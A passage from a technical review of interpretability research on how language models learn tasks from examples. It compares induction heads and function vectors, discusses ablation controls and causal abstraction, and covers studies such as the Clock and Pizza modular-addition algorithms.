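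Li and colleagues got function vectors to work in Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba, but not in Gemma 3, where task vectors did work. They suspect that Gemma 3's normalisation and the growing size of its residual stream make an added vector too weak to have an effect unless it is scaled up. If so, Gemma 3 has a usable representation of the task, but the method fails to deliver it. Before concluding that a model lacks function vectors, a researcher should at least try several scales and test whether overwriting the state works where adding to it does not.

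### Vectors from instructions and vectors from examples

A language model can also learn the task from an instruction such as "Map a country to its capital city". In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) adapted the function-vector score to such prompts. They had a larger model write the instructions and kept the five best for each task. In place of shuffled examples, they used text without information about the task: token sequences about as probable as the instruction, text from Wikipedia, or instructions for other tasks. They tested about 50 tasks on Llama and OLMo-2 models.

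In the best models, vectors from instructions raised accuracy on prompts without examples from below 20% to above 50%. But the heads that produced them were mostly different from those that produced the example vectors. The top 20 heads for each kind of vector had only seven in common in Llama-3.2-3B and four in Llama-3.1-8B. This overlap is still well above chance, since two random sets of 20 from the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B would share 0.4 on average.

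Adding the instruction and example vectors together usually worked better than adding either one, which Davidson and colleagues take as a sign that the two carry different information. However, adding the same vector twice did about as well in some models, so part of the gain comes from adding a larger vector. Choosing heads with one kind of prompt and averaging their outputs over the other gives clearer evidence. Heads chosen with instructions usually still gave a fairly good vector when their outputs were averaged over example prompts, but heads chosen with examples lost more accuracy when their outputs were averaged over instruction prompts.

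Instruction vectors worked better in models fine-tuned to follow instructions, and vectors from those models could often steer the base versions, though not for the Llama-3.2 models. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, instruction vectors had little effect at the fixed depth of one third, which Davidson and colleagues think was a poor choice for that model. They also caution that their methods cannot rule out a common representation.

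Regression and Markov-chain testbeds contain no instructions, so a match in function-vector heads can be evidence, at most, about how a language model learns a task from examples. Fine-tuning left the number of shared heads unchanged but moved the instruction-specific heads to earlier layers, so comparing heads by depth could give different results for the base and fine-tuned models.

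## Testing whether those heads cause the behaviour

To find out whether a model depends on a head to answer few-shot prompts, researchers ablate the head and measure what changes. A high induction score is not enough to show this, because it only measures the head's attention pattern on repeated random tokens. Other heads may have the same effect, or the answer may not depend on copying. The function-vector score is stronger evidence because it comes from an intervention, but it measures how much a head's output helps the model answer when the prompt's examples are shuffled. When the examples are intact, the model may have other ways of reaching the answer.

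Adding heads' outputs and removing them can point to different heads. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, did both in Gemma 2 2B, a small open Google model with 208 attention heads. Each example had three arbitrary tokens, and the third repeated the first under one rule and the second under another. Without examples, the model followed the first rule 1% of the time. Adding a function vector from ten-example prompts raised this to 86%, while a random vector of the same size left it at 0.5%. When Wessel zeroed nine heads that act after the vector and fetch the required token, the same vector raised it to only 13%. These nine heads are necessary but far from sufficient, since transplanting their outputs alone from ten-example prompts gave 18%. Wessel multiplied the vector by 25, where its effect levelled off, so the experiment shows the effect of a strong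 intervention, which may differ from what the model does unaided.

A head can also represent the task without measurably affecting the answer. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) compared the heads that had the largest causal effects to those that represented a task most consistently across formats, such as open-ended and multiple-choice questions. The two kinds occurred in similar layers, but lists of up to 20 heads of each kind barely overlapped.

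### Choosing a replacement and a control

Replacing a head's output with its average avoids the unnatural state that replacing it with zero can cause, but the result depends on which prompts the researchers average over. If they test a head on English-to-French prompts and also average over English-to-French prompts, the task information stays in place, since a function vector is a sum of such averages, and the head looks unnecessary. An average over twenty different tasks keeps only about a twentieth of that information. Yin and Steinhardt, in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, averaged over a dataset of many tasks. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, averaged over 500 long samples of ordinary text.

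Replacing a head's output with zeros can have the opposite effect to replacing it with its average. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, tested eight heads in Pythia 1B on a rule-following task with two possible answers. Replacing their outputs with zeros cut accuracy from 54.6% to 31.2%, but replacing them with their averages raised it to 63.4%. By contrast, Yin and Steinhardt got the same pattern of results whether they inserted averages, zeros or the output of another randomly chosen head.

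Removing any part of a network can do some damage, so researchers compare each ablation with the removal of equally many random heads. The random heads should come from the same layers as the ablated heads, because a layer's position affects how much harm an ablation does. Crosbie and Shutova matched theirs to the induction heads layer by layer. Random draws can also include induction heads. In a model with 1,024 heads, a random 20% will contain on average four of the 20 strongest induction heads, which makes the control ablation look too harmful. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) avoids this by drawing random heads only from outside the 300 with the highest induction scores.

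Redundancy causes the opposite error. If two heads write the same information, removing either may change nothing even though the model needs one of them, so researchers remove heads in groups of increasing size. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) grew a model from four layers to 36 by repeatedly copying blocks of layers during training. Ten of the final model's twelve strongest induction heads descended from two heads in the original four layers, so some of them may write the same information.

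In a small testbed with 12 heads, a researcher can remove each head and each of the 66 pairs without needing to sample random controls. Separating the heads' overlapping roles is harder than in a language model, because a testbed may have only one or two important heads, and the same head may both copy tokens and carry information about the task.

### Removing each kind of head separately

Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 pretrained transformers: seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, four sizes of GPT-2, and Llama 2 7B. In each model, they took two groups of heads, the top 2% by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score. In seven models, no head was in both groups. In the other five, the overlap was between 5% and 15%. But the scores were correlated. In most models, the function-vector heads were around the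 90th to 95th percentile of induction scores, and the induction heads were about as high on the function-vector score.

This correlation can mislead anyone who ablates heads by one score alone. Removing the top 10% by induction score also removes many function-vector heads, and the induction heads may get the blame for the damage. Yin and Steinhardt therefore used what they call ablation with exclusion. To remove 5% of the heads in Pythia 6.9B, which has 1,024, a researcher would take four steps:

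1. Rank all heads by induction score.
2. Cross out the 20 heads with the highest function-vector scores.
3. Replace the outputs of the first 51 remaining heads with their averages.
4. Compare the model's accuracy with that of the intact model and of a model without 51 random heads.

The test for function-vector heads is the same, with the two scores swapped. Yin and Steinhardt removed between 1% and 20% of heads in this way and measured accuracy on 19 tasks, with 100 prompts per task and ten examples per prompt. They computed the function-vector scores for this test on 26 other tasks, to avoid selecting heads on the tasks they tested.

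Removing function-vector heads lowered few-shot accuracy more than removing induction heads did, and removing induction heads lowered it more than removing random heads did. These comparisons did not exclude heads that were in both the function-vector and induction sets. As more heads were removed, the effects of removing the two sets converged, as one would expect if the sets increasingly overlapped.

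With exclusion, the induction heads lost most of their apparent importance. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing them lowered accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still lowered accuracy substantially. The two kinds of head mattered about equally in the smallest model, which has 70 million parameters, but the function-vector heads mattered increasingly more as models grew.

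The scores alone would not have revealed this trend. Average induction scores were similar in models of all sizes, and function-vector scores, which were low in both Pythia 70M and Llama 2 7B, showed no clear relation to size. A testbed and a language model could therefore have heads with equally high scores and still depend on them to different degrees.

The design favours function-vector heads. Their score measures an effect on few-shot prompts, which is close to what the experiment tests, while the induction score measures attention to random tokens. Using separate tasks for selection and testing reduces this advantage but does not remove it. With exclusion, both ablations also leave in place the heads that score high on both measures, so the experiment does not test what the model would lose without them. If such a head gets its task information by attending as an induction head does,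 the model may still depend on induction-like attention. The experiment therefore shows that large models can do without induction heads that have no strong function-vector role, but not that they can do without matching and copying.

Changes in individual heads during training are a reason to take this possibility seriously. Yin and Steinhardt followed seven Pythia models through training. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many of the eventual function-vector heads had high induction scores early on, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. The eventual induction heads had low function-vector scores throughout.

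Yin and Steinhardt offer two explanations. Induction may be a simpler mechanism that helps a model learn function vectors and then gives way to them. Alternatively, some heads may implement both mechanisms, so that their induction scores fall as their attention spreads over more kinds of position. They think the second explanation fits less well, because removing function-vector heads that lack high induction scores still hurts accuracy. Neither explanation has been tested directly, which would require suppressing induction heads during training. In either case, a comparison with a testbed depends on when in training the language model was saved, because a Pythia model saved after 5% of its training has induction heads but hardly any function-vector heads.

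Kapl and colleagues repeated the ablation with exclusion on three new models, all trained on the same 100 billion tokens. One was an ordinary transformer with 36 layers (about three billion parameters), one was the model they grew by copying layers, and one ran a block of eight layers twice in each forward pass. In all three, removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot accuracy more than removing induction heads. But when they removed larger shares of the induction heads, few-shot performance fell further in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one. How a model's layers are built or reused can therefore change how much it depends on a given kind of head, even when the training data is the same.

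### Two measures that share a name

Olsson and colleagues concluded that induction heads may be responsible for most in-context learning. Yin and Steinhardt found that function-vector heads matter more than induction heads for few-shot accuracy, and they attribute most of the disagreement to the choice of measure. Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, which Yin and Steinhardt call the token-loss difference. When Yin and Steinhardt used this measure on 10,000 documents, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with over 345 million parameters, although the gap shrank as models grew.

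An invented example shows how this can happen. The loss is the model's prediction error, so lower is better.

| Model | Loss at token 50 | Loss at token 500 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Without function-vector heads | 3.3 | 2.8 | 0.5 |
| Without induction heads | 3.1 | 2.8 | 0.3 |

Both ablations make predictions at token 500 equally bad. Removing the function-vector heads harms predictions as much at token 50 as at token 500, so the difference between the two positions stays at 0.5 and the heads appear irrelevant. Removing the induction heads does most of its harm late in the text, where there is more earlier material to copy, so the difference falls.

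Kapl and colleagues observed a similar pattern in their three models when they removed 9% of heads. After the first few tokens, the damage from removing function-vector heads largely levelled off, while the damage from removing induction heads kept growing with position. In the ordinary transformer, removing function-vector heads did more damage even to late tokens, but removing induction heads reduced the token-loss difference more. Removing one set of heads can therefore change the difference more than removing another, yet affect the predictions less.

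Few-shot accuracy and the token-loss difference also cover different stretches of text. A prompt with ten short word pairs is perhaps 50 tokens long, so it ends about where the range for the token-loss difference begins. The natural measure in the Markov-chain testbed is how much predictions improve along the sequence, which is closer to the token-loss difference than to few-shot accuracy. Anyone who finds that induction heads drive that improvement and then looks for the same effect on word-pair prompts in a language model is comparing two different behaviours.

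The choice of measure does not fully explain the disagreement. Olsson and colleagues' strongest causal evidence came from small models with only attention layers. Yin and Steinhardt found that in models with fewer than 160 million parameters, neither kind of head affected the token-loss difference more than random heads did. However, all their models also had multilayer perceptrons, which may provide other ways to improve predictions. Excluding function-vector heads may also have contributed to the disagreement.

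### Tasks that depend on induction heads

Crosbie and Shutova measured few-shot accuracy directly and still found that induction heads matter. They removed the 1% or 3% of heads with the highest induction scores from Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. In Llama-3-8B, 1% is about ten heads. In some tasks, the model had to decide whether a string of letters followed a pattern, such as X H X H for repetition, and answer "Foo" or "Bar". In another task, it had to decide whether a pair of words matched certain categories, such as a fruit followed by an animal. The table gives accuracy in percent for Llama-3-8B with ten examples, where guessing gives 50%.

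| Task | Intact model | Without 1% induction heads | Without 1% random heads | Without 3% induction heads | Without 3% random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition (X H X H) | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Recursion (V D D D) | 91.5 | 67.9 | 86.5 | 52.9 | 84.6 |
| Centre-embedding (X B V B X) | 80.4 | 53.0 | 74.6 | 50.7 | 71.5 |
| Word categories | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |

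Removing ten heads lowered accuracy by up to 32 points on the letter tasks, and removing 3% of heads brought the model close to guessing on all three. On the word task, accuracy fell little until 3% were removed. Crosbie and Shutova report that, on ordinary language-processing tasks, removing the heads brought few-shot accuracy close to the accuracy without examples.

They also tested whether the heads' attention pattern caused the effect, using attention knockout, which leaves a head in place but stops it from attending to tokens that followed similar tokens earlier in the prompt. On the repetition task, knockout in 1% of heads lowered performance by 26.0 points, compared with 31.6 for removing the heads entirely. On the word task, knockout in 3% of heads lowered it by 17.2 points, compared with 30.0 for removal. Most of the effect therefore comes from matching earlier tokens, and the rest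 from something else the heads do.

Yin and Steinhardt's explanation is that Crosbie and Shutova did not exclude function-vector heads. This may be part of the reason, but probably does not account for the largest drops. In the 12 models Yin and Steinhardt examined, at most 15% of the top induction heads were also top function-vector heads. If Llama-3-8B is similar, at most one or two of the ten removed heads were top function-vector heads, although a single head can have a large effect.

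The tasks differ too. Recognising X H X H requires comparing letters with earlier letters, which is what induction heads do, while naming an antonym or a capital city requires knowledge from pretraining. Letter patterns could therefore plausibly depend on induction heads, and word mappings on function vectors. The results on ordinary language tasks fit this explanation less neatly, and repeating those experiments with exclusion would show how much of the effect remains.

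Some heads don't fit either category well. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied off-by-one addition, in which the examples teach the model to add one to the correct sum. The heads responsible are organised like an induction circuit, but they pass on the operation "add one" instead of a token to copy, and each head contributes a different piece of that operation. A study that sorts every head into "induction" or "function vector" would have to classify these heads arbitrarily.

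### Training for induction heads

If induction heads caused few-shot learning, training a model to form stronger ones should improve its few-shot accuracy. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tested this by mixing short copying exercises into the training text of language models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. Each exercise was 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 tokens, either in the same order (forward copying) or reversed (backward copying). One mixture used only forward copying, one used only backward copying, and a third chose between the two at random. At the start of training, an exercise preceded half of the natural texts, and this share fell steadily to zero. A baseline model was trained only on natural text, and all models of a given size used the same amount of computation.

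Sabry and Belz's measurements are more mixed than their summary, which reports a reliable increase in induction-head activity. In the two smaller sizes, induction heads appeared two or three layers earlier in the models trained on exercises, and slightly more heads acted as induction heads. At 1 billion parameters, the baseline had the earlier and higher peaks. The backward exercises produced hardly any heads that copy backwards at any size.

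Few-shot accuracy did not reliably improve. At 1 billion parameters, the best model trained with exercises scored 24.3 on 14 standard benchmarks, and the baseline scored 24.2. The differences at smaller sizes were similarly small. On 19 simple word tasks from Todd and colleagues, the 1-billion baseline was clearly better than the models trained with exercises. The exercises also made the models worse at predicting natural text, though the gap was smaller for larger models.

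The researchers then zeroed the strongest induction head in every layer and compared the effect with that of zeroing one random head per layer. The table shows the change in each 1-billion-parameter model's average score on the 19 word tasks, relative to the intact model.

| Training text | Induction heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Natural text only | −19.5% | −4.0% |
| With forward copying | −14.5% | −2.6% |
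| With backward copying | −12.9% | +0.7% |
| With both | −8.7% | −4.0% |

Sabry and Belz conclude that the baseline depends on a few essential induction heads, while the exercises spread copying ability more redundantly over several heads. The data support a weaker version of this. In every model, removing induction heads did more harm than removing random ones, but after subtracting the effect of random removal, the baseline lost only slightly more than the backward-copying model (15.5 points versus 13.6).

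The ablation removed one head from each layer, 30 of 720 in total (about 4%). In the baseline, 12 of the removed heads had a positive induction score, compared with 6 in the forward-copying model. The baseline may have lost more accuracy simply because the ablation removed more working induction heads from it.

The results for the smallest models are noisier. At 0.13 billion parameters, removing random heads from the baseline raised its score by 17%, while removing induction heads lowered it by 22.6%. Shuffling the outputs in the examples did not lower these models' scores, so they were probably not using the relation between inputs and outputs.

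Sabry and Belz did not exclude function-vector heads from the ablation. Given the correlation Yin and Steinhardt found, some of the zeroed heads may also have carried task information, so the 19.5% fall cannot be attributed to copying alone. The experiment also cannot show whether the exercises changed the model's function-vector heads, because Sabry and Belz measured heads only for forward and backward copying. Repeating the ablation with the top function-vector heads excluded, and with head outputs replaced by their averages instead of zeros, would address both the overlap and the harm that zeroing itself can do.

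Even so, the experiment shows that synthetic data can raise a head's induction score without making the model's few-shot answers depend more on that head. So finding strong induction heads in a testbed trained on copying is weak evidence that its few-shot accuracy depends on them.

### Heads that oppose the right answer

Wang found that heads in a group did not all work in the same direction in three Pythia models with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Researchers who ablate groups of heads usually assume that they do. Each prompt showed four pairs of digits labelled A or B according to a hidden rule, and the model had to label a fifth pair. For example, if pairs that sum to more than 7 get A and the rest get B, then (3, 5) and (4, 5) get A, (1, 2) and (2, 3) get B, and the model should label (6, 3) A. One family of tasks used comparisons like this, and another used divisibility of the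 sum.

Wang first selected candidate heads by their direct contribution to the correct label, taking those whose contribution depended significantly on the labels in the examples, together with the 20 to 27 heads that had the largest contributions in either direction. Wang then compared pairs of prompts that had the same question but different rules, to test whether each head moved the answer towards or away from the correct label. Heads that supported the correct label are called writers, and heads that opposed it are called cancellers. Across the six combinations of model and task family, there were 54 writers and 27 cancellers, counting a head once for each task family in which it had a role.

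Zeroing the cancellers raised accuracy in all six combinations, by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points, on 500 new prompts each. In Pythia 410M on the comparison rules, the writers and cancellers almost exactly offset each other. Removing the writers changed the log probability of the correct label minus that of the wrong one by −0.25, removing the cancellers changed it by +0.29, and removing both changed it by 0.00. Testing all 14 heads only as a single group would therefore have wrongly suggested that they have no effect.

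Ranking heads by the size of their effect solves the problem only if the researcher keeps the sign. On the comparison rules, the 20 heads with the largest effects in each model included 9 of the 14 cancellers but only 1 of the 27 writers. On the divisibility rules, the same ranking gave mostly writers.

A canceller on one task can help on another. When Wang ran Pythia 410M on antonym prompts and zeroed the cancellers for the comparison rules, the score of the correct antonym fell by 1.56. Averaging a head's effect over many tasks, as the function-vector score does, can therefore give a value near zero for a head that matters on every one of them.

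These models could barely do the rule tasks, scoring between 54.6% and 60.8% with two possible answers, so some of the cancellers may belong to a computation that the models have not learned well. Wang also selected heads differently from Todd and colleagues, whose score favours heads that restore the right answer, and notes that the overlap between the two selections is unknown. The evidence therefore concerns candidate function-vector heads. It most strongly supports a warning that ablating a group of heads can show no effect because two large effects cancel out.

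### How the examples add up

Ablation shows which heads matter but not how a model combines several examples into one representation of the task. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, studied this mainly in Gemma 2 2B. They computed a function vector for each prompt, instead of averaging over many prompts. To isolate the contribution of one example, they blocked the last token's attention to all the other examples and computed the vector again. They then fitted the full vector v as a weighted sum of the separate ones:

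v ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Each weight belongs to a position in the prompt and is the same for all prompts in a batch. The average cosine similarity between the fitted and the true vector was at least 0.925, and the fit explained at least 87.5% of the variance. Adding the fitted vector to a prompt without examples had most of the effect of adding the true one.

The weights depend on where the function-vector heads attend. On ordinary prompts, the heads attended more to later examples. To test whether content also matters, Wang, Wang and colleagues built prompts in which two thirds of the examples were ambiguous. In a past-tense task, a pair such as "put: put" fits both "give the past tense" and "repeat the word". The heads attended more to examples that fit only one task.

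Much of this preference came from the examples influencing one another. In a ten-example version of the past-tense task with three unambiguous examples, those three normally received 61% of the attention that went to examples. When the researchers blocked attention between examples, the share fell to 32%, close to the 30% that equal attention would give. They also copied parts of the normal run into the blocked run, either the heads' attention pattern or the content the heads read. Copying the attention pattern improved the function vector more consistently than copying the content.

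In Gemma 2 2B, the heads weighted examples mainly by how clearly they identified the task, whereas in the gradient-step construction for the regression testbed, each example's weight depends on the query. When Wang, Wang and colleagues replaced the query, total attention to the examples usually fell, but on most ambiguous tasks the preference for clear examples changed less than when they replaced the examples. Capitalisation tasks were an exception because the query helped determine which rule applied.

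Wang, Wang and colleagues also present a theoretical model that behaves like the language model in these respects. It has softmax attention and multilayer perceptrons, and its tasks come from a discrete set instead of a continuous range of coefficients. A testbed with discrete tasks may therefore represent this part of a language model better than linear regression does.

One would also expect this pattern from a learner that weighs tasks by the evidence for them. If "put: put" is equally probable under two tasks, it leaves the odds between them unchanged, and the evidence from independent examples adds up in log-odds. But the function vectors add up as activations, and the experiments did not compare their weights with Bayesian odds. The similarity is a reason to run that comparison in a testbed where the odds are known.

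## Deciding whether two models share a mechanism

Even if ablations show that a testbed and a language model both depend on function-vector heads for their few-shot answers, whether they share a mechanism depends on how much has to match. The standard could be a match in function, algorithm or circuit, or in the causal links between intermediate quantities.

| Standard | What has to match | How researchers test it |
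|---|---|---|
| Same function | The outputs, over a stated range of prompts | Compare predictions, especially where candidate procedures disagree |
| Same algorithm | The intermediate quantities and their order | Read quantities from each layer |
| Same causal structure | How a change to one intermediate quantity alters later ones and the answer | Replace the quantity in each model and compare the effects |
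| Same kind of component | The type of part that does each step, such as a copying head | Score the heads and ablate them |

A model can meet one of these standards and fail another. In *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026) built a testbed that learns facts from documents and must then recall them from few-shot prompts such as "Niagara Falls, Canada. Colosseum, Italy. Parthenon,", where the answer is "Greece". For a simplified one-layer version, they worked out weights that solve the task with two heads. The relation head adds 1 to the score of every country, and the subject head subtracts 1 from the score of every fact that does not belong to the Parthenon. Greece therefore scores 1, Italy and the Parthenon's building date score 0, and the Colosseum's building date scores −1.

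In the documents, a special token marks which kind of fact comes next, and the relation head reads that token. Few-shot prompts have no such token, so in the weights for those prompts the relation head infers the kind of fact from the answers in the examples. Both versions have the same two heads and combine their outputs in the same way, but only the few-shot version infers the task, which is the part that matters for in-context learning. The two versions therefore share a mechanism if that means having the same components, but not if it means running the same algorithm.

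### Causal abstraction in a small example

To compare causal structure, a researcher has to match a network's activations to the variables of an algorithm. Causal abstraction is the theory of such matches. An algorithm abstracts a network if changing one of the algorithm's variables has the same effect on the answer as changing the corresponding activations. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes the theory as a common language for research on the algorithms inside neural networks.

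*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) uses a task with four items, split into two pairs. The answer is yes if the items match in both pairs or in neither. One algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. For A A B C the results are yes and no, and for D E F F they are no and yes, so the answer is no in both cases.

Suppose we run the algorithm on A A B C but replace its first result with the one from D E F F. It then compares no with no and answers yes. If some part of the network holds the first result, copying that part's activations from the D E F F run into the A A B C run must also change the answer to yes, although neither prompt gives yes by itself.

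One swap is not enough to show that the part stores the comparison, because the part might store only the first item. Copying that item would turn A A B C into D A B C, for which the answer is also yes. A swap from D D E F separates the two possibilities. Its first pair matches, as in A A B C, so the answer stays no if the part stores the comparison and changes to yes if it stores the item. Researchers therefore run many swaps and report the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree.

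Networks often spread a variable over many neurons, so researchers look for an alignment map, a reversible transformation of a layer's activations that gathers the variable into a few coordinates. They swap those coordinates, reverse the transformation and run the rest of the network. Most published work uses a linear map, in effect a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible map.

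### Why the map needs a limit

Sutter and colleagues prove that, if any map is allowed, every algorithm for a task abstracts every network that solves it, given a few assumptions. One is that different inputs never produce identical activations in a layer, so the activations identify the input and a flexible enough map can compute any variable of any algorithm from them. Another is that every layer has some activations that lead to each possible output, so after a swap the map can set the activations to ones that produce the output the algorithm requires. In effect, the map computes the algorithm and the network only converts the result into an output.

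Sutter and colleagues tested whether such maps can be learned in practice, using a reversible neural network as the map. They ran the test on Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters, using sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The candidate algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named.

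With the non-linear map, this algorithm fitted models with random weights perfectly at every size. It also fitted the two smallest trained models, though less well, even though they never learned the task. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but the most flexible map was nearly perfectly accurate at every step, including before training. A linear map was nearly perfectly accurate only in the fully trained model, and its accuracy roughly followed the model's own performance.

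These results are evidence against unrestricted maps, not against swapping activations as a method. When Sutter and colleagues tested the map on names it had not been trained on, its accuracy was low, so it had partly memorised the training names. Restricting the map to be linear is reasonable but has drawbacks. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, which suggests that they too can learn some of it, and other researchers have found that networks encode some information non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues recommend choosing the map case by case.

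A researcher who fits flexible maps between gradient descent and both a testbed and a language model would probably get high scores for both models, and would probably also get them with Bayesian updating in place of gradient descent. The comparison is informative only if the researcher chooses the type of map beforehand, tests it on held-out tokens, and repeats the procedure on untrained copies of both models.

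### Many explanations of one network

Restricting the map does not guarantee a single answer. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute exclusive or, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. An algorithm can compute this as "a or b, but not both" or as "a without b, or b without a", and the intermediate steps differ. The network was small enough for them to list every possible explanation.

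They first looked for circuits, here meaning subsets of neurons and connections that still compute XOR (exclusive or) after everything else is removed, and found 85 that made no errors. For each one, they listed the ways of reading its neurons as logic gates that fit the activations. There were 536 on average. They then worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching for neurons that behaved like the algorithms' variables when activations were swapped between inputs. Both algorithms matched the network with perfect accuracy, and there were 159 different ways to map them onto neurons altogether.

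As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. No network had only one interpretation of its circuits. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These counts make comparing two models look harder than it is, because Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible even if they differ only in which neurons implement the same algorithm. A testbed and a language model can share an algorithm without any correspondence between their neurons. More seriously, two different algorithms passed the test in the same network. If a testbed and a language model both pass the test for one algorithm, they might also both pass it for a rival algorithm, so the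 researcher has to test the rival too.

Training a network to compute more logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. A testbed trained on a single family of tasks may therefore leave more explanations open than a model trained on many. But language models are far larger, and larger networks had more explanations in these experiments. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks differ drastically from language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale has to show why.

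### Two algorithms for one sum

Separately trained networks can also learn different algorithms for the same task, as Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Clock and the Pizza*. Their networks learned modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, where 10 + 4 = 2, but with 59 numbers instead of 12. The two algorithms they learned both begin by placing the numbers on a circle.

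The Clock algorithm adds two numbers by adding their angles on a circle. On a 12-hour clock, 10 lies at 300° and 4 at 120°. These add up to 420°, which is the same as 60°, the position of 2. Adding the angles requires multiplying the coordinates of the two points, which attention can do.

The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint of the two numbers on a clock face. The midpoints of 1 and 3 and of 12 and 4 lie in the direction of 2, and the midpoint of 9 and 7 lies in the opposite direction, towards 8. All three pairs add up to 4 on the clock, and their midpoints lie on the same line through the centre. The network therefore only has to find the line, which it can do with absolute values instead of multiplication. But if the two numbers are opposite each other, their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line and so doesn't identify the sum.

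The table gives the score of the correct answer when a network uses a single circle.

| Sum | Angle between the numbers | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 = 2 | 0° | 1 | 1 |
| 12 + 2 = 2 | 60° | 1 | 0.87 |
| 11 + 3 = 2 | 120° | 1 | 0.50 |
| 10 + 4 = 2 | 180° | 1 | 0 |

Trained networks make up for such gaps by using several circles with different spacings. In one Pizza network, keeping only one circle gave 32.8% accuracy, and keeping three gave 91.4%.

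Zhong and colleagues found the Clock algorithm in a standard one-layer transformer and the Pizza algorithm in a version with constant attention weights. On each circle of the second network, the Pizza formula explained over 99% of the variance in the output scores and the Clock formula about 75%. Networks between these extremes switched sharply from one algorithm to the other as attention strength and network width varied.

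Zhong and colleagues also report that small changes to the initial weights can lead a model to learn a different algorithm from the same training data. The random seed sets the initial weights, so a mechanism found in one training run of a testbed may not appear in the next. Their evidence comes from arithmetic, and few-shot testbeds may be more or less stable, but training several copies with different seeds would test this with little compute. If the copies use different mechanisms, researchers comparing the testbed with a language model have to state which copy they used.

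*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that Pizza and Clock networks share one algorithm at a more abstract level. In both, each cluster of neurons favours a set of roughly evenly spaced answers, and the network combines the clusters to pick one answer. The paper describes this as an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders after division by several others.

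The two descriptions are compatible, since one concerns how a network computes each partial result and the other how it combines them. Which one to use depends on the purpose of the comparison. The abstract description is enough to explain why both networks succeed. Predicting which sums a damaged network will get wrong requires knowing whether it uses the Clock or the Pizza algorithm, because only Pizza scores depend on the distance between the inputs.

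### Testing for equivalence without naming the algorithm

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to determine whether two models use the same algorithm without first describing it. They define two interpretations (descriptions of a model's algorithm) as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can list every such model, so they approximate the definition with a test they call Congruity:

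1. Find the components of each model that the task needs, and alter some of the others. This produces a variant that should still have the same mechanism.
2. Run both models and their variants on the same inputs and record their activations.
3. Measure how well a linear transformation turns the activations of one model into those of another. Give a 1 if the first model is at least as close to its own variant as to the second model, and a 0 otherwise.
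4. Repeat the comparison from the second model's side and add the two results. Average this sum over many rounds, call the average s, and compute 1 − |s − 1|.

If the two models share a mechanism, the second should look like one more variant of the first. Each model is then closer to its own variant in about half the comparisons, so s and the Congruity score are both close to 1. If each model is always closer to its own variant, s is 2 and the score is 0. If there are 100 rounds and 200 comparisons, and the model is closer to its own variant in 150 of them, s is 1.5 and the score is 0.5.

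If the first model is always closer to its own variant and the second never is, the formula also gives s = 1, which misleadingly indicates a perfect match. This could happen if altering the unneeded components barely changes the first model's activations but changes the second's a lot. Examining the two sides separately before adding them would reveal the problem.

Sun and Toneva first tested the method on transformers whose algorithms they had written. The transformers had to decide whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Four algorithms sorted the numbers and two used counting. The researchers made 100 variants of each. They then compared models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families, with 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters, on sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi. Earlier studies had found that the two families use different circuits for that task.

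| Comparison | Average Congruity |
|---|---|
| Among the sorting algorithms | 0.43 |
| Sorting against counting | 0.01 |
| Within the two language-model families | 0.73 and 0.92 |
| GPT-2 against Pythia | 0.13 |

The test therefore reproduced the known groupings, though two Pythia models scored unexpectedly high against GPT-2 models. Small and large Pythia models appear to share a mechanism on this task, but in Yin and Steinhardt's ablations, few-shot answers depended less on induction heads in larger models. So whether a small model can stand in for a large one depends on the behaviour.

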